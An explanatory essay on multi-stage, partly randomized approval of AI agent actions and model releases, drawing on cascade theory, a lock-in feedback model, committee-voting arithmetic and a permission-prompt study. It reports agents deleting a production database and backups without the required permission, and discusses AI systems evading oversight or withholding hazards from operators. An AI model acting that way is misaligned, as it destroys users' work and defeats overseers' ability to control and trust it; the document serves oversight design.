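# Randomized multi-stage approval of consequential AI decisions

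## What the proposal is and which decisions it suits

Randomized multi-stage approval is a proposed way to decide whether an AI system may take a consequential action or whether a company may deploy a new AI model. Each request goes through several rounds of review, and part of the process is random, such as which cases get a closer look. It is meant to keep the people responsible from becoming certain too early and locking in a bad decision.

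The proposal combines four older practices. In sequential testing, a statistician examines data as they arrive and may stop early, under rules that limit the error rates. A staged rollout expands the use of a product in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. A waiting period puts a fixed time between a decision and its execution. Random selection picks cases for checking with a known probability. For example, the software company SAS (2025) describes a "random" stop that pauses only some of an AI system's runs for a human quality check.

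No one appears to have published a test of all four together, so the case for combining them rests on evidence about the parts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which an AI system repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty. In that model, however, a proposal gets at most one check, and the human cannot override an action the AI takes without asking.

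### Two examples

Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself, asks permission to delete records from a production database, the live data a business runs on. On April 24, 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted such a database without asking. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with one call to the cloud host Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

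Abdelwahab gives the account of the host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The access token that the agent found on the user's machine had the widest permissions Railway offers. Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a 30-hour outage followed. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

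The other example is a company deciding whether to deploy a new model, first to its own staff and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into similar stages. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse at scale after public release.

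Staff use may warrant approval even though the public is not yet exposed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends risk assessment to some internal uses, out of concern that a model might get around its oversight mechanisms.

### Terms

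An approval stage is one round in which a proposal passes, fails or goes back for more work. A reviewer is a person or an automated check that gives a judgment at one stage. The overseer is whoever is responsible for deciding whether the AI may act or whether a company may deploy it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group acts as a reviewer and recommends safeguards. Company leaders act as the overseer and approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee monitors their decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this arrangement may change.

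An approval process can err by passing a proposal that should have failed (a false approval) or by blocking one that should have passed (a false refusal). In the database example, a false approval destroys records the business needs, while a false refusal might leave in place personal data that the business had promised customers it would erase. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors for both errors. Before each irreversible step an agent takes in a simulated back office, the supervisor must either let the step proceed or replace it with another, and it can replace only one step per run. Letting an agent make a mistake counts against the supervisor, and intervening on an agent that was going to succeed can too. The test needs to score both errors because a supervisor that refused everything would never make a false approval but would be useless.

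The proposal is meant to prevent premature certainty, which is more confidence than the evidence supports. Certainty can also be justified. If a deletion request lists every record, the owner of the data has confirmed that the records are obsolete, and a trial restore from backup has worked, overseers should be nearly sure, and a process that kept them in doubt would only waste their time.

Past outcomes can partly show whether an overseer is overconfident. Estimates are calibrated when they match outcomes, so about 90% of the things an overseer calls 90% likely should happen. If an overseer gives each of 200 deletions a 99% chance of being safe, about two should go wrong. If twenty do, the overseer was overconfident, though no single decision would have shown it.

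Premature lock-in happens when a decision or belief becomes hard to reverse before the evidence justifies people's confidence in it. Sometimes the act itself can't be undone, such as permanently deleting data. Lock-in can also happen while the act is still technically reversible. For example, a company will find it hard to reverse its decision to launch a new model once it has announced a date and its staff have rebuilt their work around the model.

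Automated reviewers can have the same fault. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents given identical data in high-stakes analysis tasks still reached different conclusions, which closely followed their prior beliefs. Those beliefs did not appear in the task or in the record of the decision. A human who reads only the record may therefore see a confident recommendation and be unable to tell how much of the confidence came from the data.

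### Sorting decisions

How much review a decision deserves depends on how easily someone can undo it, how much harm it can do and how often it recurs.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the surrounding system as much as on the action. At Railway, a deletion made from the dashboard could be undone, but the same deletion made through the programming interface took effect immediately. People can also misjudge whether an action is reversible. After the deletion at PocketOS, the backups looked unavailable to the customer, although Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Other owners may be unable to recover their data. In October 2026 an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season and months of work with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

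Model releases vary in the same way. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the resulting risks as spreading irreversibly.

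A simple inequality brings harm and cost together. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is bad, *L* the loss if a bad one goes ahead, and *s* the share of bad proposals that review catches. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one proposal, *f* the share of good proposals that review wrongly refuses, and *d* the cost of each wrong refusal. Review pays for itself when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *d*

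The left side is the loss that review avoids, on average, per proposal. The right side is what review costs, false refusals included.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small edits a day to test data, one in a hundred is wrong, and each wrong edit costs $20 to reverse. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends a minute on each edit and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Reviewing every edit would cost $1,000 a day and save only $180 (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × $20). Reviewing 50 edits at random would cost $50 a day, and after 20 working days the reviewer would have checked 1,000 edits and found about nine wrong ones. If the reviewer found 45 instead, the overseer would know that the agent or its work had changed and that they should step in.

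Now suppose the agent proposes one production deletion a month, again with a 1% chance of being wrong, but a wrong deletion loses $2 million and can't be undone. Three reviewers spend two hours each, which costs $360 in total. Together they catch 90% of bad deletions and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones, and each wrong refusal costs $500. Review prevents an average loss of $18,000 per deletion and costs about $410. Checking only a random 5% of these deletions would be a bad way to save money, because it would leave $19,100 of the $20,000 expected loss.

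Overseers also learn very little from rare acts. At one deletion a month and a 1% error rate, the first bad deletion comes after 100 months on average. Even if one deletion in ten were wrong, a full year would pass without an accident 28% of the time (0.9 to the twelfth power). An overseer who grows confident after a clean year therefore has almost no evidence for that confidence. Overseers can learn from the outcomes of frequent, reversible acts, but for rare, irreversible ones they need the evidence beforehand. Several approval stages and a waiting period give them a chance to gather it.

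Making the act reversible may reduce the expected loss more than adding reviewers does. Suppose there is no review, but a 48-hour window for reversing deletions lets the owner catch 95% of the wrong ones in time, and each restoration costs $1,000. The expected loss falls from $20,000 to about $1,010.

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | How often | Treatment that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
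| Agent edits test data | Yes, cheaply | Small | Hundreds a day | Let it act; check a random sample |
| Agent deletes production records, with an undo window | For 48 hours | Large if nobody notices | Monthly | One approval, then a notice to the owner |
| Agent deletes production records, no window | No | Large | Monthly | Several stages, a wait and a tested backup |
| Company deploys a model to its staff | Access yes, effects only partly | Large | A few times a year | Several stages, with few users and narrow permissions at first |
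| Company releases a hosted model to the public | Access yes, effects no | Very large | A few times a year | The full process, widening in steps |
| Company publishes a model's weights | No | Very large | Rarely | The full process, all of it before release |

None of these treatments works well for acts that are frequent, harmful and irreversible, such as an agent sending large payments all day. There are too many to review each one carefully, and a random sample would miss most of the harmful ones. It is usually better to change the act by capping its size or delaying it. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar suggestion from Google Cloud, "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions in groups so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit.

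The arithmetic is least reliable for the highest-stakes decisions. A business can estimate *p* for edits to test data by counting, but nobody has a comparable count for the release of a model more capable than any before it. For that decision, the inequality is useful only for identifying which guesses matter most.

### Schulman's informed approval

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed an early version of the central idea in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023). He assumed that developers had made AI systems do roughly what people intend. Even then, he argued, AI-run companies would be faster and easier to manage than human ones, and economic pressure would lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines. To counter this, he proposed what he called a leash, which would require the AI to ask a human for approval before any consequential action. Such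 actions would include high-value transactions and acts that significantly affect a person, such as firing someone.

The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay", so the AI might need to teach the background first and even set a quiz. Schulman thought developers could start using this kind of rule immediately, because it already helps against phishing when an assistant is about to spend money or hand over credentials.

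Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed. Because it slows things down, he expected heavy pressure to drop it. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing things they should be allowed to do, and many of the benefits of AI could be lost as a result. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

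The quiz directly counters unearned confidence by testing whether the approver has understood anything. But half an hour of teaching for each of 1,000 daily edits would take 500 hours a day, so informed approval suits rare and serious decisions.

A further weakness of Schulman's leash is that the model itself enforces it, and that kind of restraint failed at PocketOS. The agent had reportedly been instructed not to take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and Mallett reported that it later stated it should have asked first. A 48-hour window in the host's software works whether or not the agent asks. Another weakness is that the system seeking approval also chooses what the human learns. If its conclusions follow from prior beliefs that don't appear in the record, a well-taught human may pass the quiz and still inherit the bias, unless some of the evidence comes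 from another source.

### How current products tier their confirmations

Commercial agents already sort actions by risk, as Bengio and colleagues describe in a companion report to the Consensus. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents either ask the user for confirmation or return control so that a person can change the details before anything runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool under a policy the developer sets.

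Singapore's government framework for AI agents uses similar criteria. It lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. The list omits frequency, which matters in practice because people who face too many prompts start approving without reading.

In the products the companion report describes, a single confirmation is generally enough to let an action proceed. The report also favours graduated autonomy, under which approval requirements loosen as an agent proves reliable. This works for frequent actions, where a record builds up quickly. But ten thousand faultless edits to test data are weak evidence about the agent's first request to delete a production database, so a sensible policy would keep a separate record for each kind of action.

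## How overseers become too certain too early

Overseers can become too certain by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three reviewers approve a deletion. The overseer has good reason for confidence if each reviewer found separate evidence that the deletion is safe, but much less if the second and third relied on the first, even though the record shows three approvals in both cases.

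### Updating beliefs in odds

We can see how much difference this makes by using odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Even odds (1 to 1) mean a 50% chance that the claim is true, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. Under Bayes' rule, we account for new evidence by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

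Suppose an overseer starts at even odds that a deletion is safe. One reviewer runs a trial restore from backup and gets a result that is four times as likely if the deletion is safe as if it is not, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. A second reviewer questions the data's owner, a third looks for software that still uses the records, and both find equally strong evidence of safety. If the three reviewers' errors are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a 98.5% probability that the deletion is safe.

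Now suppose the second and third reviewers only read the first one's report and agreed with it. They would have agreed whether or not the deletion was safe, so each of their approvals has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the deletion is safe stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. An overseer who still multiplies the odds by 4 for each of the three approvals will put the chance of a bad deletion at 1.5% when it is 20%. If a bad deletion loses $2 million, the expected loss is $400,000, but the overseer will estimate it at about $31,000.

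An approval is also weak evidence of safety if the reviewer approves nearly everything. If a reviewer passes 99% of safe deletions and 95% of unsafe ones, each approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. Three such approvals, even if independent, would raise the overseer's confidence that a deletion is safe from 50% to only 53%.

### Information cascades

Careful reviewers can also end up repeating each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens when people decide in turn and see what earlier people chose but not why. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

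Their simplest model can describe an approval process. Half of all proposals are good. Each reviewer privately examines the proposal and gets evidence that correctly indicates whether it is good 70% of the time. Reviewers vote one after another and see all the earlier votes. They approve if the proposal seems more likely good than bad, refuse if it seems more likely bad, and toss a coin if the chances are equal.

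1. The first reviewer follows their own evidence, so the vote reveals what that evidence was. Suppose it is an approval.
2. The second reviewer approves if their own evidence is favourable. If it is unfavourable, it cancels out the first reviewer's, and they toss a coin. Suppose they approve too.
3. The third reviewer knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did. Even if their own evidence is unfavourable, they put the chance that the proposal is good at 57%, so they approve.
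4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have approved in any case and learns nothing from that vote. They are in the same position as the third and also approve, as does everyone after them.

Two early refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two reviewers disagree, their votes cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

For a good proposal, the first two votes start a cascade of approvals 59.5% of the time and a cascade of refusals 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the process starts again. A long chain therefore ends in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time (19.5 ÷ 79), whether the proposal is good or bad. A single reviewer would be wrong 30% of the time, so a hundred reviewers in a chain do little better than one. A majority vote of only 11 independent reviewers would be wrong about 8% of the time.

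Cascades also happen quickly. With 70% accuracy, the chance that none has started after ten reviewers is about 0.04%.

An overseer who treats eleven approvals in a row as independent would put the odds that the proposal is good at about 11,000 to 1. The actual odds in the chain are about 3 to 1, a 75% chance, because only the first two votes carried any information.

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) describes an experiment that produced cascades. People guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from, and earned money for correct answers. Each person saw a private draw and heard the earlier guesses. When the early guesses matched, it was rational for later people to follow them regardless of their own draws, and they usually did.

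In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment. They also tried a version that rewarded people for matching what others reported, and again saw substantial cascades. A company creates a similar incentive if it rates reviewers by how often they agree with the final decision.

Judging an urn is much simpler than judging an AI deployment. Each participant had one well-defined piece of private evidence, whereas reviewers of a new AI system may not know how accurate they or their colleagues are. The experiments support the mechanism, but the 25% figure depends on the model's assumptions.

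### Feedback between reviewers and an AI

In a cascade, influence runs one way, from earlier reviewers to later ones. But if reviewers consult an AI system that has learned from them, their opinions can come back to them. For example, an AI might read the reviewers' comments after each round and write a summary for the next. A reviewer who finds their own opinion in the summary may take it as confirmation.

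*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this loop. A group of *N* agents, which can be people or AI systems, tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how often a new model will cause a certain kind of harm. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement with some random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements. Its aggregate belief also includes what it hears from others, and the agent passes on this aggregate belief.

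A table of numbers called the trust matrix, *W*, records how much each agent relies on each of the others. An entry of 0 means that one agent ignores another. An entry of 0.5 means that it counts the other's stated precision, or confidence, at half its face value, and 1 means that it accepts it in full. If *p* lists the precision of the agents' private beliefs and *q* that of their aggregate beliefs, then in each round

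*q*(new) = *p*(new) + *W* × *q*(old)

Each agent then averages its own measurements with the others' beliefs, weighting each by its precision after discounting for trust. This treats the others' beliefs as independent evidence, but they partly repeat the agent's own earlier opinion, so the agent counts that opinion twice. It then passes on the overconfident belief, and the others count it again.

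Qiu and colleagues apply this to one AI and *N* − 1 people who talk to the AI but not to each other. The AI trusts each person to the degree λ1, and each person trusts the AI to the degree λ2. When a belief travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ1λ2. Below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's belief approaches the truth. Above 1, the echoes grow faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes ever more confident in an estimate that is wrong. The threshold is therefore

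(*N* − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

With one AI and four reviewers, *N* is 5. If all the trust values are 0.4, the result is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, below the threshold. If they are all 0.6, the result is 1.44, above the threshold. The table tracks both groups and gives each reviewer's confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it.

| Rounds | Measurements the whole group has made | Reviewer's confidence, trust of 0.4 | Reviewer's confidence, trust of 0.6 |
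|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 26 | 80 |
| 20 | 100 | 63 | 765 |
| 30 | 150 | 102 | about 5,200 |

After 20 rounds at the higher level of trust, each reviewer is as confident as if they had seen 765 measurements, although the group has made only 100, so one more measurement can hardly change their mind. The earliest evidence also has the most influence, because reviewers have counted it the most times. The first four rounds eventually supply about half of the weight in the group's belief, however long the process continues.

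Adding reviewers can make this worse. At a trust of 0.4, four reviewers are well below the threshold, but seven are above it (7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12). Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so large groups don't necessarily lock in.

The central theorem as printed mistakenly states that the private average fails to reach the truth above the threshold. Trust has no effect on an agent's own measurements, and their average always approaches the truth as they accumulate. The proof in the appendix and the discussion around the theorem both concern the error in the aggregate belief, so the theorem is best read as a result about aggregate beliefs.

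The result also depends on nobody noticing the loop. Reviewers who knew that the AI's summary contained their own comments could discount it. Qiu and colleagues name other forces that counter lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, but they don't settle how strong these forces are.

#### Simulations and usage data

The same researchers simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion. The agents consulted an "authority" that they were told was an expert, but its views actually came from the group. Both the agents and the authority ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views.

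The agents' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and this held across eight runs. In one simulation about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, opinions averaged about 0.5 at first and ended close together near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

This shows that agents can converge without new evidence, but we can learn little from it about false beliefs, since the topics were matters of opinion. The instructions may also have pushed the agents toward the extremes by requiring them to take an unambiguous stance and forbidding them to call the issue complex.

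Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If a feedback loop were narrowing people's views, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after the site switched to a model trained on newer human data.

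The results were mixed. On the main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend bent downward at all three model updates the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences between them, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Among less active users, variety tended to rise with use, perhaps because people were finding new uses for the model.

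Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. The evidence is even weaker for approval processes, because a narrower range of topics in chatbot conversations is very different from a reviewer's unjustified confidence in a particular decision. The mathematical model is more useful here because it describes a specific problem to look for, in which people's own opinions return to them and are mistaken for new evidence.

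### When repeated rounds correct a mistake

Repetition can also correct a wrong belief. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* illustrates this with a warehouse robot that plans to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the human operator can't see. Only the operator knows how much each possible outcome matters.

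A safe retrieval gains 430 points on average and a hazardous one loses 840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they expect the retrieval to gain 49 points on average (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840) and would allow it. They would refuse only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%. The robot predicts that asking would achieve nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. The operator isn't wildly overconfident, but a belief that is only slightly too low is enough to lead to the wrong decision.

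If the robot keeps making the same kind of retrieval, the operator learns from the results. With these numbers, one hazardous retrieval is always enough to correct the operator's belief, but the average loss by then is 840 points. Nine times in ten the load falls, which never happens when the shelf is sound. The rest of the time, the pick looks normal but some instability appears later. That instability is twice as likely with a bad bracket, so it raises the operator's estimate that the bracket is bad from 30% to 46%.

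Learning takes longer when bad and good proposals usually look alike. The expected number of rounds is at least *L*/η and at most (*L* + *M*)/η, where *L* is how far the operator's belief must move in log-odds, η is how far a result moves it on average, and *M* is the most that a single result can move it toward recognising the hazard.

Suppose a faulty agent causes a visible problem in 5% of its actions and a sound one in 1%. An overseer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and will step in once that estimate passes one third. If the agent is faulty, the formula gives an average of 55 to 94 actions before the overseer steps in. That many actions would take hours for an agent that makes 1,000 edits a day, but four and a half to eight years for one that makes one production deletion a month.

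The operator can learn much faster if the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard and the operator understands this. The request is then conclusive evidence of a hazard, so the operator can stop the retrieval before anything falls. If the operator takes the request into account only from the next round, one hazardous retrieval still goes ahead. If the robot asked before every retrieval, its requests would carry no information about the hazard.

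These results depend on strong assumptions. Learning from outcomes works only if the operator sees them, knows how likely each one is with a sound shelf and with a faulty one, and counts each outcome only once. The quality of the robot's proposals must also stay the same from round to round, and the operation must survive its early accidents. Learning from requests requires a truthful robot, and the robot in the model is truthful because it shares the operator's goal. An AI with its own reasons for wanting a proposal approved might not mention the hazard.

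Outcomes can also show an overseer that they trusted an agent too much, but a refused proposal has no outcome, so an overseer who wrongly distrusts an agent may never find out.

People in both models get new evidence every round, yet repetition helps in the warehouse and hurts in the feedback loop. The difference is that the warehouse operator counts each result once, while the reviewers in the loop also count each other's opinions repeatedly, until those opinions outweigh the measurements.

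### What feeds false certainty in an approval process

Adding stages does not help if reviewers at each stage adopt the view of the previous one. Suppose a proposal needs approval at every stage, and reviewers are 70% accurate and follow the voting rule in the cascade example. A single refusal ends the process, so later reviewers see only approvals. About 19.5% of bad proposals pass the first two stages, and all of these then pass every later stage, however many there are. Three independent reviewers would pass only 2.7% of bad proposals, but they would also pass only 34% of good ones, compared with 59.5% under the cascade rule.

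Reviewers can interrupt a cascade by passing on their evidence as well as their votes. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with showing people only earlier decisions, in which case a cascade never reverses without some outside disturbance. When people also see the evidence behind the decisions, even those who follow the majority add their evidence to the common pool, so enough contrary evidence eventually changes people's choices. For a deletion, the third reviewer should therefore receive the log of the trial restore, not just a note that the second reviewer was satisfied. Hiding earlier votes until everyone has voted can also keep a cascade from starting.

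Evidence from outside the chain also helps. A cascade rests on so little information that one public finding can get people to use their own judgment again, even if it is slightly weaker than a single reviewer's own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for people who are 75% accurate. With no outside evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one independent finding becomes public per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. A five-stage approval process is too short to wait for rare findings, so it would need to schedule a new test between stages.

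Once a cascade has started, more public evidence can only help, because people no longer learn anything from each other's choices. But weak public evidence released before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because it influences the first person's choice and so makes that choice less informative to the next person. A sketchy preliminary assessment sent to every reviewer at the start could have the same effect.

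The order of reviewers matters too, because the others may simply copy a more accurate reviewer who votes first. If the first reviewer is 71% accurate and all the others are 70% accurate, every later reviewer does best to copy the first, so the whole chain is wrong 29% of the time. If the first reviewer is only 69% accurate, the second relies on their own evidence, later votes carry more information, and a long chain is wrong about 20% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that the least accurate people should decide first, although they doubt that this would happen by itself. A company that assigns its reviewers can arrange this by having the senior expert vote last.

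Randomness in the wrong place can make wrong decisions more likely. In the original example, reviewers toss a coin when their own evidence conflicts with an earlier vote, so their votes don't reliably show later reviewers what they found. If they followed their own evidence instead, a long chain of reviewers would be wrong about 16% of the time rather than 25%.

Reviewers also need to be careful about how they weigh the assessment of an AI that takes part in the review. If the AI writes its assessment before it sees any reviewer's opinion, reviewers can treat that assessment as a separate source. If it revises the assessment after each round of comments, its growing confidence may come from the reviewers' own opinions, so they should treat only the results of new tests or data as new evidence.

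## How many approvals to require, and from whom

Requiring another approval stops more bad proposals, but it also stops more good ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this trade-off for organisations choosing investment projects, and the same arithmetic applies to an AI agent's requests.

### Combining approvals

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways to arrange a pair of reviewers. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, so a proposal that one refuses can still go ahead if the other approves it.

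Suppose each of two reviewers approves a given kind of proposal with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, passes the proposal with probability *a*². A polyarchy, which requires only one, passes it with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*a*(1 − *a*) for good and bad proposals alike, so it makes more false approvals and fewer false refusals than the hierarchy.

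The better arrangement depends partly on how strict the reviewers are. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses. A polyarchy then does better if a reviewer's chances of approving a good proposal and a bad one add up to less than 1. For example, very strict reviewers might approve 50% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. Two such reviewers would pass 75% of good proposals and 19% of bad ones as a polyarchy, but only 25% and 1% as a hierarchy.

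Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to a committee of *n* reviewers that requires at least *k* approvals. The chance that exactly *j* of them approve is

C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. Adding this up for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives the chance that the proposal passes. With three reviewers, that is *a*³ if all must approve, 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³ if two must, and 1 − (1 − *a*)³ if any one may.

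The table applies these formulas to reviewers who each pass 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. The last column gives the cost of the errors for the production deletions described earlier, where 1% of requests are bad, a bad deletion costs $2 million and a wrong refusal $500.

| Rule | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals passed | Average cost of errors per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 90% | $4,050 |
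| All three must approve | 0.8% | 72.9% | $294 |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 97.2% | $2,094 |
| Any of three may approve | 48.8% | 99.9% | $9,760 |

Letting any one of the three reviewers approve a request is much worse here than having a single reviewer. A company can end up with this rule by accident if an agent is allowed to resubmit a refused request until someone approves it.

The same rule works well for stopping things. When the proposal is to halt an agent that seems to be malfunctioning, wrongly refusing is usually more dangerous than wrongly approving. If any one of three reviewers could order a halt, and each recognised 90% of the cases that need one, together they would catch 99.9% of those cases, provided their errors were independent. They would also order many unnecessary halts, so the rule makes sense only where a halt does little harm.

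### Choosing the number of approvals

Sah and Stiglitz's condition for the best number of approvals amounts to asking what a given vote says about the proposal. Let *g* and *b* be the chances that a reviewer approves a good proposal and a bad one. As before, *p* is the chance that a proposal is bad, *L* is the loss if a bad one goes ahead, and *d* is the cost of a wrong refusal. A proposal with exactly *j* approvals out of *n* should pass if

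(*g*/*b*)ʲ × ((1 − *g*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ⁻ʲ > *pL* / ((1 − *p*)*d*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the vote. The right side compares the expected loss from passing everything with the expected loss from refusing everything.

For the production deletion, the right side is about 40. Three approvals have a likelihood ratio of 91, which exceeds that. Two approvals and a refusal have a ratio of 2.5, so the company should require all three approvals. If a bad deletion cost $100,000 instead of $2 million, the right side would be about 2, and two approvals would be enough. If it cost more than about $4.5 million, even three approvals wouldn't justify the deletion. The company would then need more or better reviewers, or a way to undo the deletion.

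Sah and Stiglitz derived general rules from this condition. A committee should require more approvals when the typical proposal is worse. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the requirement should grow by less than the number of members added. A simple majority is best when reviewers are equally likely to make either kind of error and approving every proposal without review would break even on average.

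The approval rule can change the mix of proposals. Sah and Stiglitz noted that people tend to develop the kinds of projects that are likely to be accepted. An overseer who changes the number of required approvals should therefore re-estimate *p* afterwards.

Reviewers can work one after another or all at once. Sequential review stops at the first refusal, so with three of the reviewers in the table, a bad proposal takes 1.24 reviews on average (1 + 0.2 + 0.04) and a good one takes 2.71. Stopping early saves a lot of work if many proposals are bad. But when 99% are good, the average is 2.7 reviews instead of 3, which saves only about $37 per deletion if each review costs $120. Reviewing all at once is faster.

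These results assume that the approval rule doesn't change how reviewers judge. In practice, reviewers who know that two colleagues will also check a proposal may check it less carefully. If this raised each reviewer's chance of passing a bad proposal from 20% to 58%, requiring three approvals would protect the company only about as well as one careful reviewer (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.2).

### Shared errors

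Reviewers often make the same mistakes, because they read the same documents, had the same training or copied one another in a cascade. Suppose that half the time all three reviewers judge a proposal alike, as if they were one person, and the other half they judge independently. Three required approvals then pass

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%

of bad proposals, 13 times as many as with fully independent errors. They pass 81.5% of good ones.

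This reverses the decision about the production deletion. The likelihood ratio of three approvals falls from 91 to about 8, below the 40 required for the deletion. After a unanimous vote, the expected loss from going ahead is about $2,600, compared with $500 for refusing. An overseer who assumed independent errors would estimate the loss from going ahead at about $220 and allow the deletion.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem. If the company required ten approvals and all ten reviewers still judged alike half the time, about 10% of bad proposals would pass, because adding reviewers doesn't reduce the errors they all make together. Meanwhile, the share of good proposals that pass would fall to about 62%.

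An overseer can measure shared errors by giving two reviewers the same 100 proposals known to be bad. If each reviewer misses 20, they should have about four misses in common if their errors are independent, but about 12 if they share a judgment on half the proposals and judge the rest independently.

### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

The reviewers in these examples catch 80% of bad proposals, but people approving an AI agent's commands may catch far fewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had been asking users to approve individual commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

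Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran.

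The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

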